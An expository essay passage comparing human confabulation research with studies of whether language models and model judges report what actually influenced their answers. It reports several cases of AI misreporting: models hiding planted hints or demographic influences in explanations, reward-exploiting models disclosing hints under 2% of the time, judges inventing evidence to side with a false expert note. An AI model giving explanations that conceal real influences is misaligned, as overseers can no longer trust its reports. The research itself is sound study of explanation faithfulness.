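Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, let models answer a question and later change their minds, with the first answer either visible or hidden. The models stuck to their answer more when they could see it. To test whether they were anchoring on any visible answer, the researchers told them that the answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. The models changed their minds in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that chance could explain. The models had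 stuck to the visible answer because they believed it was theirs, or at least because it was labeled as theirs.

In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for choice-supportive bias, using memory and evaluation tasks adapted from research on people, and found that LLM agents can show it. The result is directly relevant to model judges because the models were assessing options, not just answering questions.

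Anyone who asks a judge to check its own verdict should therefore hide the verdict or attribute it to someone else. The bias also makes false attribution more worrying, because a judge that accepts "you preferred B" might go on to favour B, as people did with the faces they were handed. Neither of these studies tested that.

### From a missed swap to a wrong label

Wu's last experiment tested how many wrong labels it takes to degrade a reward model. Wu took 160,800 preference pairs from the Anthropic dataset, reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, and trained two kinds of reward model on each version. One used DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the other used Gemma, with 2 billion. Wu then measured the reward margin, which is how much higher the model scores the preferred response than the rejected one on average,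 on 8,552 new pairs.

Wu estimates that the margin halves when 16.3% of the labels are wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of fresh pairs that the reward model orders correctly, changes little, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the shrinking margin. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

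The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures diverge. If nine in ten raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. If 20% of the labels then flip at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting difference drops to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 points, which is about half the original margin but still puts A ahead. With unlimited data, randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels would never reverse the order.

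A reward model's margins should shrink when its labels conflict more, so a smaller margin is not in itself a fault. In the final step of preference training, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a developer can compensate by lowering it.

Wu also found changes in how the reward model ranked responses, which are harder to repair. With 30% of labels reversed, the model ranked 20.4% of the pairs differently from one trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by much less, because some of the changes were improvements and offset some of the mistakes. The model also relied more on length, with the correlation between a response's length and its score rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29.

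Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of several responses, and scored the picks by a separate standard. The clean model's picks beat random ones by 0.335 points. A reward model trained with half of its labels reversed did no better than random, although its own scores for its picks kept rising, which is a good reason not to trust a reward model's own scores. But reversing half of the labels at random leaves no information about preferences in them, so that model could hardly have beaten random picks.

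The missed swaps in Wu's experiment could not have produced wrong labels, because the website recorded each label before it showed the wrong response. A rater who chose A and then praised B still left a label for A in the data. The swap tests what people notice and how they explain themselves, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for the labels. A reward model trained on labels that were 91% wrong would learn the reverse of the raters' preferences.

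To connect the two experiments, Wu also has to assume that a sixth to a third of recorded choices would have been different if the developer had changed some irrelevant detail of how it asked. Wu calls this a "preference construction problem", meaning that raters form a preference while answering rather than report one they already have. Missed swaps fit this explanation, since a rater with a firm preference should be harder to fool, but they fit equally well with a rater who chose firmly and then stopped reading. The 69 reasons that describe the original choice seem to fit the second case better. Asking the same people about the same pairs again, without a swap, would be a more direct test.

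The dataset already contains disagreement, which complicates the comparison with any real error rate. Wu infers from the 63% agreement between researchers and raters that 10 to 15% of the original labels are noise, and adds the deliberate reversals to that. The 10 to 15% estimate may be too low, because if both groups made independent errors equally often, 63% agreement would require an error rate of about 24% for each.

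The premise also has to specify the kind of error. Random reversals shrink the margin because they push in both directions, whereas a bias towards length always pushes the same way. Wu tried reversing only the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, or only the 30% with the smallest, but neither matches a consistent bias towards some feature of the text.

### Putting a word in a model's mouth

Experimenters can manipulate a language model in more ways than a human rater, because they can write its answer for it and alter its internal processing. Writing part of a model's reply in advance is called prefilling, and the model then continues the conversation as though it had produced the text itself.

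In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran a swap test on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random, unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model typically said it was an accident, which is close to the truth, since it had not chosen the word.

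Lindsey then repeated the exchange but altered the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey added this pattern to the activations while the model read the sentence, before the forced word appeared. The model then claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

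Several controls count against general confusion as the explanation. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the pattern for the matching word reduced the rate of disowning more than adding the pattern for another word. Adding the matching pattern later, while the model read the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to test whether the added pattern had overwritten what it was reading. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and many of the others showed a weaker effect. Lindsey used a single wording of the question, and warns that such abilities are unreliable and that this kind of interference never occurs in normal use.

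This result is almost the opposite of the card trick's. Johansson and colleagues let people make a real choice and then falsified the outcome, which most people accepted. When Lindsey falsified a model's outcome, the model rejected it unless Lindsey also falsified the traces of what it had been about to say. To do the same to a person, an experimenter would have to plant the thought of the other woman's face before handing over her picture.

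Differences in set-up explain part of the contrast. A random word after an unrelated sentence is a much cruder substitution than one attractive face for another. Lindsey's question also allows for an accident, whereas "why did you choose her?" assumes she was the person's choice. So the experiments do not show that models are better than people at catching swaps.

Lindsey's experiments separate two claims that a single reply can contain. The claim "I meant to say that" depends on the model's internal state, because changing the activations changes the answer. The model's explanation of why the word came to mind has no such basis, since Lindsey supplied the word. In one example the model began an explanation, then backed away from it as too strange. In another it confidently gave a more plausible one. A listener would find the second reply more convincing, although both explanations were false.

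Derek Shiller argues in *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* that even the claim of ownership need not involve introspection. Anything trained to predict text has to keep track of what fits. On the internet, people often follow a stray word with an excuse, such as a cat on the keyboard, so a good predictor will predict a disavowal after a word that doesn't fit. The model has already worked out what was likely to come next, and reusing that result takes less computation than working it out again. The added pattern may simply mark "bread" as a natural continuation, in which case the word wouldn't seem out of place and the model wouldn't predict an excuse.

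Shiller accepts that the model probably consults its earlier processing, and Lindsey suggests a similar mechanism, in which a circuit compares the output with earlier predictions. They disagree mainly about whether this counts as introspection. On either account, the model has some information about whether a word was its own, but neither implies that it has any about why the word appeared.

### Swapping a model's stated preference

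A random word doesn't replace a real choice, so it only loosely resembles the swapped photograph. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, came closer by reversing preferences that models actually express. They drew up 1,527 questions with two options, such as independent or blockbuster video games, and for each model kept those it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation, then asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text itself.

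Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text as inserted. The detection rate depended heavily on the question. With the most effective version, the same model detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. As with people in the choice-blindness studies, a low rate of reported swaps may partly reflect how the experimenter asks.

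The model's next choice often contradicted what it said. Wang and colleagues invented an earlier turn in which Opus 4.5 preferred blockbusters. In 28% of trials, the model claimed that turn as its own but still went back to its usual preference. They found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model said the text was not its own, while a clash with its preferences mainly affected whether it departed from the text. People in the face experiments, by contrast, tended to shift towards the option they had been handed. But the models had firmer preferences to return to, because Wang and colleagues had removed every question on which the model wavered, whereas the faces were roughly matched for attractiveness.

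Models almost never report interference unprompted. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an odd word such as "scarf" or "rowboat" while the model was still writing. Across 19 openly available models, fewer than 0.1% of replies said that a word had been replaced. Some models remarked that a word was out of place, in up to 46% of replies, and then gave an innocent explanation. One said it had been trying to be playful, another apologised for a mistake it hadn't made, and a third attributed the word to a typo in the user's question.

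These reasons are confabulated in a plain sense, since Cetoli had inserted the words. The low rate of reports is harder to interpret. Between 62 and 97% of the replies, depending on the model, became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and the substitutions continued while the model was commenting on them. The models were also fairly small, and nothing in the conversation suggested tampering. Cetoli found that all 19 models' predictions became less certain after a substitution, whether or not the model remarked on it. This resembles the widened pupils of people who said nothing about a swapped photograph, and it is just as ambiguous, because a stray "rowboat" makes any sentence harder to continue.

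## Experiments with influences that people do not report

Researchers can expose a false reason by swapping a photograph, but only for a choice that the person never made. To test the reasons people give for their real choices, researchers can change one detail of a situation for some people and not for others, check whether the groups respond differently, and ask people what influenced them. People have left out a cause if the detail mattered but hardly anyone mentions it, and have named a false one if it made no difference but many say it did. Psychologists first used this design on people, and AI researchers now do much the same with language models by planting hints in prompts.

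*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made experiments on unreported influences famous. The paper concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices.

### Stockings, detergents and a noisy saw

In the stocking experiment that Bortolotti discusses, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a bargain store near Ann Arbor, Michigan, and asked shoppers which was the best quality. Almost none of the 52 shoppers noticed that the pairs were the same. Wilson (2002) recalls in *Strangers to Ourselves* that 12% chose the pair on the far left, 17% the next, 31% the third and 40% the one on the far right. Shoppers explained their choices by the knit, sheerness or elasticity, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, all but one said no. The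 exception was a woman who had just learned about order effects in a psychology course. She had picked the second pair from the left, not one of the favored pairs on the right, so she probably got her answer from the course.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and were then asked to name things such as a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson expected the pair "ocean-moon" to make people think of the brand Tide. Eight such cues raised the average share of students giving the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but the students almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

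People also named causes that had no effect. Ninety students watched a documentary, some of them while Nisbett, posing as a construction worker, ran a power saw outside the door. Students who heard the saw rated the film very slightly higher than students who did not, yet 55% of those who heard it said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly, and most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating. His manner had affected how they judged these features, but they said the features had made them like him less.

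These experiments are a poor guide to how often people are wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. They also admit that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. For example, they had expected the saw to spoil the film.

### Answering from shared theories

People readily give reasons for their responses. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they find these reasons by judging what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than by introspection. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have asked themselves why people generally enjoy parties. They might then check their memory for anything that rules this out, such as the presence of people they dislike. The answer may well be right, but an outsider could have given it too.

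This theory predicts that outsiders who only hear a description of the situation will give the same explanations, including the same wrong ones. Nisbett and Wilson's main test was an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows in which women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other women, the observers, never saw the file and predicted how such details would affect their own judgments.

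The researchers averaged the reports, predictions and actual effects for each of the five details, then correlated these averages across the details. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports compared with actual effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
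| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that grades should count, but observers were just as accurate (0.98). Readers could have reached the right answer through either accurate introspection or a correct theory, so we can't tell from this agreement which one they used. The other three rows are better evidence for the theory, because both groups agreed on wrong answers, which is harder to explain unless they relied on the same mistaken theory.

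These correlations are uncertain, however, because each is calculated from only five pairs of averages. With so few pairs, a value of 0.14 is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Averaging can also hide self-knowledge. If some readers found the coffee incident endearing and others found it off-putting, and all reported their reactions accurately, the average report and the average effect might both be close to zero.

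Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that readers did have access to their mental processes.

### What group averages can show about individuals

An effect on a group does not show which members were affected. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have chosen each pair of stockings. The reported percentages correspond to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people, so 11 more people than expected chose the two pairs on the right. Position could therefore have changed as few as 11 choices, and most of the shoppers who denied its influence may have been right. Still, position probably changed at least 11 choices, and no shopper mentioned it.

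The same applies to the detergents. If a cue raises the share of people who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway. To allow for this, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many people each cue had influenced and compared that with the number who said, when asked directly, that it had. For some of the eight cues, nobody reported an influence. For at least one, the number who reported an influence was more than double the number the cue had probably affected. So the reports were a poor guide to the cues' influence even across the whole group.

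Leaving out a cause is also different from giving a false one. If a student thought of Tide partly because of "ocean-moon" and partly because there was always a box of it at home, "My mother uses it" would be a true but incomplete reason. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right to say that something else mattered more.

In an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people gave false reasons for how they had solved a problem. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to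 be useless. All the people in this group said that the twirling weight had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

### Did position cause the choice?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop an objection that Smith and Miller raised against the stocking experiment. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs from left to right. Suppose they compared each pair with the one before and switched to the new one if it was no worse. Because the stockings were identical, they would end up with the pair on the far right, even though they were judging quality throughout. They could then truthfully say that they had chosen on quality and that position had not influenced them. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had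 unconsciously influenced that choice.

If everyone had followed this rule and found no difference between the pairs, all 52 shoppers would have chosen the pair on the far right, but only 40% did. The rule may still describe some of them, and Nisbett and Wilson suggested that a habit of shopping around might explain the effect. Nobody asked the shoppers how they had compared the stockings, so we can't tell how many followed the rule.

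Even if the rule explains the choices, it only partly vindicates the reasons shoppers gave. It makes their denials that position influenced them defensible, but a shopper who took the last pair because it was no worse than the others, and then praised its superior knit, still gave a false reason. A philosopher commenting on the review by Newell and Shanks asks why shoppers who used such a rule did not report it, and answers that identical stockings practically invite confabulation because there is no good reason to prefer any of them. The philosopher compares testing introspection this way to testing colour vision in the dark.

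That is a fair criticism of the stocking experiment, but it applies less well to the others. Nisbett and Wilson also found a position effect when 378 people evaluated four different nightgowns, and again nobody mentioned it. The students watching the teacher also had plenty of real features to judge.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This may defend introspection, but it is little help to someone who collects reasons in order to learn about causes.

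### When and how researchers ask

Newell and Shanks set four conditions for testing whether people are aware of an influence. Researchers should ask during the decision or soon afterwards, ask about the information people actually used, give them good cues for remembering it, and make sure that embarrassment or a wish to please doesn't distort the answers. They conclude that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails these conditions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate that evidence.

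Shoppers in the stocking experiment explained their choice as soon as they had made it, so timing is not much of a problem. The researchers then asked directly about position, so the questions were not too vague either. But Nisbett and Wilson write that shoppers often gave the interviewer a worried glance, as if they were "dealing with a madman", and concede that some may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. In the saw experiment, the experimenter apologised for the noise before asking whether it had affected the ratings, which may instead have encouraged people to say yes.

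People might report influences on their choices more accurately if researchers trained them to watch their own thinking or interrupted them in the middle of a decision. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their experiments don't rule this out. They tested whether people can answer an ordinary question about a choice a few seconds or minutes after making it, which is also when a rater usually fills in a comment box.

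### Do people know more than observers?

Smith and Miller also complained that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position, because wrong reports of a cause count against introspection, while correct reports may just come from applying a correct theory. Nisbett and Wilson did offer a test, under which people show awareness only if their reports are more accurate than observers' predictions. Newell and Shanks cite three later studies in which participants passed it.

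But Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people may sometimes do better than observers because they know private facts, such as what they were paying attention to or how they usually react to strangers who slap them on the back. They counted this as knowledge of mental contents, not of mental processes. This makes their claim about processes very hard to test, because almost any advantage over observers could come from private facts. Johansson and colleagues quote the psychologist Peter White, who concluded about a decade later that tests comparing participants with observers had been inconclusive and that refining them further would probably be "an empty methodological exercise".

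Few researchers have repeated the original experiments. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, partly replicated the job-applicant experiment and added a group told to memorise the information. As in the original, people who formed an impression as they read were wrong about what had influenced them, but the reports of those who had memorised the information matched the actual effects. Perhaps people who memorise the details form a judgment only when asked, and work it out from the same remembered details they then cite. If so, people's accuracy depends partly on how they reached the judgment, and a single answer to whether people know their reasons would be misleading.

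Wilson later came to a similar view. In *Strangers to Ourselves*, he accepts that the distinction between contents and processes is "not very tenable", because a chain of conscious thoughts, each leading to the next, is both a series of contents and a process. He instead distinguishes the conscious self from an "adaptive unconscious" that people cannot observe. He still holds, as he and Nisbett had argued, that people have to infer the cause of a response when the adaptive unconscious produces it. But he says the original argument was wrong about responses that conscious thoughts produce, because people do have privileged access to those causes.

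Wilson's revised view allows that some reported reasons are accurate, but it gives no simple way to recognise them. He imagines a customer who orders a chicken sandwich because it is a little healthier than her usual burger. She was thinking this when she ordered, so her reason seems accurate. But suppose that meeting a very overweight person earlier in the day had made her think about her own weight. Then she knows part of the cause but not what set it off. Wilson adds that an unconscious intention might have produced both the thought and the order, in which case the thought did not cause the order.

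### Moral dumbfounding

In related studies, interviewers challenged people's reasons until those people had none left. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students stories about actions that most people find repugnant but that, in the stories, hurt nobody. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. When students objected that a child might have birth defects, or that the siblings would suffer emotionally, the interviewers reminded them that the story ruled this out. Many students eventually admitted that they could not explain their judgment but still insisted that the act was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and argued that moral judgments usually come from intuition and that people look for reasons afterwards.

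Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that many people who seem dumbfounded do have reasons, which the experimenters had ruled out. Their participants often did not believe that the incest between the siblings was harmless, even though it was described that way in the story. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is a moral reason even if an interviewer won't accept it. Once the researchers counted such reasons, very few participants were truly dumbfounded.

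If people confabulated in these interviews, they did so when they gave the reasons they later abandoned, not when they admitted they had no reason. But keeping a judgment after a reason for it has been rebutted doesn't prove that the reason never mattered, because someone may have had several reasons or may privately doubt the rebuttal. To find out whether harm affected the judgment, researchers would have to vary the harm in the story and compare the judgments, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the details they studied.

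### Which influences people miss

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause correctly if they had noticed it, it was plausible and there were few other plausible causes. For example, someone hit by a stranger will know why they dislike the stranger. They expected people to do worst with influences that seem trivial or irrelevant, such as an object's position, the order in which they saw things or a contrast with the previous item. People may also overlook tone of voice, posture or the absence of something, such as a friendly greeting. And they may blame something conspicuous that had no effect, such as the noise of a saw during a film, because noise usually spoils a film.

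By this reasoning, a rater who rejects an AI response because of an obvious arithmetic error can probably report that reason correctly. If the rater also preferred the other response partly because it came second, they are much less likely to mention the order.

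## Experiments with influences that models do not report

Researchers can repeat Nisbett and Wilson's kind of experiment on a language model, with the large advantage that a model can answer the same question twice with no memory of the first attempt. Shoppers would remember a row of stockings they had already seen, so researchers have to compare groups of shoppers. With a model, they can add an influence, called a cue or a hint, to the second prompt and see whether that particular answer changes. If it changes to match the cue, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

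### Counting unreported cues

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions with four options each, then asks them all again, adding to each that a professor favours an option the model did not choose the first time. The model switches to the professor's option on 300 questions and to one of the other two options on 60, and keeps its answer on 640. Of the 300 explanations for answers that followed the professor, 81 mention the professor, so the disclosure rate is 27%.

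Some of those 300 switches would have happened anyway, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on another try. Nothing in the prompt favoured the other two options, yet the model switched to them 60 times, or about 30 times each. So about 30 of the switches to the professor's option were probably chance as well, and for those there was no influence to report. Without them, the rate is 81/270, or 30%. In general:

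corrected rate = mentions / (switches to the cued option − switches to other options / number of other options)

The correction changes the rate more when the cue is weak. If the model had switched to the professor's option only 60 times and mentioned the professor in 12 of those cases, the correction would raise the rate from 20% to 40%.

This formula assumes that when the model's answer changes by chance, it moves to every option equally often. Researchers can also design the experiment so that fewer chance changes are mistaken for effects of the cue. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, ran each case three times without the cue and three times with it, and compared the majority answers. *CRoS* (2026) takes open-ended questions that the model has already answered correctly and adds a hint towards a wrong answer, which the model is unlikely to give by chance.

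The usual disclosure rate leaves out cases in which the cue made no difference. Suppose that, in the example, the professor also appears in 192 of the 640 explanations for unchanged answers. That is 30%, the same rate as for changed answers, so a reader could not tell from a mention of the professor whether the professor had mattered. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) therefore sort cases by whether the cue changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, then calculate the correlation between the two. A model that mentioned every cue would have a perfect disclosure rate but a correlation of zero.

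### From option A to planted hints

The design became well known through *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and three colleagues. Their prompts began with a few solved multiple-choice questions, and in one version the answer to every solved question was A. Models then chose A more often on the new question, and their explanations argued for A on its merits without mentioning the pattern. In another experiment, the models read vague stories about two people and had to say which one had done something. Their answers tended to follow social stereotypes, while their explanations cited details of the story.

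Those models wrote out their steps because the prompt told them to. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). It used six kinds of hints, including a user's opinion, a visual mark on one option and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

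Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the rate at which models disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models disclosed least when the hint appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%). The low disclosure rates found in 2025 therefore do not hold for all reasoning models.

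These percentages depend partly on the method used to decide what counts as a mention. Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but it could change the order of the ones in between. For hints about a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

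Acknowledgments also appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, based on a keyword count. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their final answers. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the trace. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

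### Searching for influences that nobody planted

Planted hints reveal only the influences that a researcher thought to plant. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences on seven models' decisions about job candidates, loan applicants and university applicants. For each task, another language model read 30 of the applications and proposed features that might affect the decision, such as gender or writing style. For each feature, it then wrote two versions of each application that differed only in that feature.

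A pair is informative when it flips, meaning that the model accepts one version and rejects the other. Random flips should go in both directions about equally often, so a clear surplus in one direction shows that the feature affects the model's decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues called the influence unreported if the model cited the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs that flipped.

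Claude Sonnet 4 was given two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its stated reason for rejecting one was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. It approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which amounts to about 92 more approvals. Where the two versions received different decisions, 12.4% of the responses gave religion as a reason.

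The surplus shows that religion affected some of Claude's decisions, but not which ones. The stocking experiment likewise could not show which shoppers were affected by the stockings' position. Any single pair, including the one with the contrasting remarks about debt, might have flipped by chance. Running each version many times would show whether religion affected the decision in that pair.

Most of the other unreported influences moved acceptance rates by two to six points. Where gender mattered, the models favoured women, and where race or ethnicity mattered, they favoured minority applicants. The search also found influences that earlier studies had not looked for. Two models approved more loans when the application was written formally, and one preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish although the job description did not require it. These effects are systematic but not necessarily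 unfair. Their direction is less certain than their existence, because the rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended feature. A quality check had already removed 42% of the proposed features, many for this kind of reason.

To test the method, the researchers gave one model secret instructions to favour certain features and not mention them. The search found 85% of these hidden biases. It also correctly left out every bias the model was told to state openly.

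Grok 4.1 Fast had unusually few unreported influences, partly because its responses mentioned demographics so often. For one feature related to race, 67.5% of its ordinary responses mentioned the subject, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But the scoring counted a dismissal as a mention. In loan decisions, Grok described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did affect the decision, this remark is worse than no mention, because it denies a real cause, yet the scoring counts the influence as reported.

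### What model judges leave out

A model judge's explanation is more like a rater's rationale than an answer to a quiz question is, because the judge and the rater both defend a choice between two responses. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges compare 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories. They gave each text an invented label, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", and then swapped the labels. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, in how often a judge picked the first text under the two labellings.

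| Label | Judge | Texts | Shift in verdicts | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Date | GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Date | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Author's education | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Author's ethnicity | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |

The mention rates cover all the explanations, including those for verdicts that the labels did not change, so they are not disclosure rates as defined in the worked example. A mention rate of zero, however, does mean a disclosure rate of zero. Date labels changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts on stories, and none of its explanations mentioned a date. In the last row, by contrast, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half of its explanations, but swapping the labels hardly affected its verdicts.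 An auditor who relied on these explanations would have suspected an effect of ethnicity and missed the effect of dates.

The wording of the task may have encouraged the omissions. The judges had to give their verdict first and then "a brief explanation of why this response is better". Like a rater's comment box, that instruction is close to a request for a justification, and a date doesn't justify preferring a story. *The Silent Judge*, a 2025 study with some of the same authors, also found that judges never mentioned the labels and cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

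The length and order of responses also affect judges' verdicts. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favored padded responses over shorter ones, Claude favored the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve such tests, including ones for position, length and claims of authority, and subtracted the changes expected by chance. The median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts, slightly more than GPT-4o's 8.7, so newer judges do not seem less susceptible to these influences.

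Those figures concern verdicts. Scoring whether an explanation discloses an influence is harder for length than for a label. A judge that calls the longer response "more thorough" might be reporting the influence of length, describing a real difference in content, or justifying a preference for padding. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with their scoring, which misses cases where a model names a stand-in for the feature. Comparing a response with a padded version that adds no content would help, because calling the padded version "more thorough" would then be false.

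Judges that can check the facts themselves can still be influenced. Brown and colleagues gave four judges the record of an AI agent's work and tools for inspecting the results, such as access to the database the agent had edited. They then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and contradicting the judge's earlier verdict on whether it met all the requirements. The notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task.

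In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had copied all 200 rows of a database, as the task required, but failed the agent anyway. Brown and colleagues had three models, including one of the judges, classify such reversals. In 67 to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge investigated properly, stated the right conclusion, and then sided with the note. In other reversals, judges invented evidence or an extra requirement to support the note's conclusion, which is much closer to confabulation.

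In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal (2026) proposes that a judge should commit to its evidence before scoring and ranking the responses. This might stop a judge from finding evidence to suit a verdict, but the Claude judges usually had the right evidence already. When Brown and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4.6 cite specific evidence for each requirement, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. Telling the judge in one sentence not to defer to earlier reviews reduced that share to 5%, but it also reduced how often a correct note fixed a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%.

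### What an admission is worth

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models questions that included a hint towards a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials, but when Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them.

The numbers do not support that conclusion well. The 20.7% includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to report. The question was also still in the conversation when Mehta asked about hints, so a model could have found the hint by rereading the question. As with the word pairs in Nisbett and Wilson's detergent experiment, noticing the hint would not mean that the model knew how it had affected the answer.

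When Mehta told the models in advance to look for hints and report them, they mentioned every hint. They also reported hints in 68.2% of the questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. Telling them only that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference.

A model may also describe its own bias fluently without judging any better. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked which was by a 17-year-old boy, which by a 28-year-old woman and which by a 45-year-old man. The boy's answer was the most formal, and the man's was mostly about hockey tickets. After each attempt, Lee revealed who had written each answer and asked the model what had led it to its choices.

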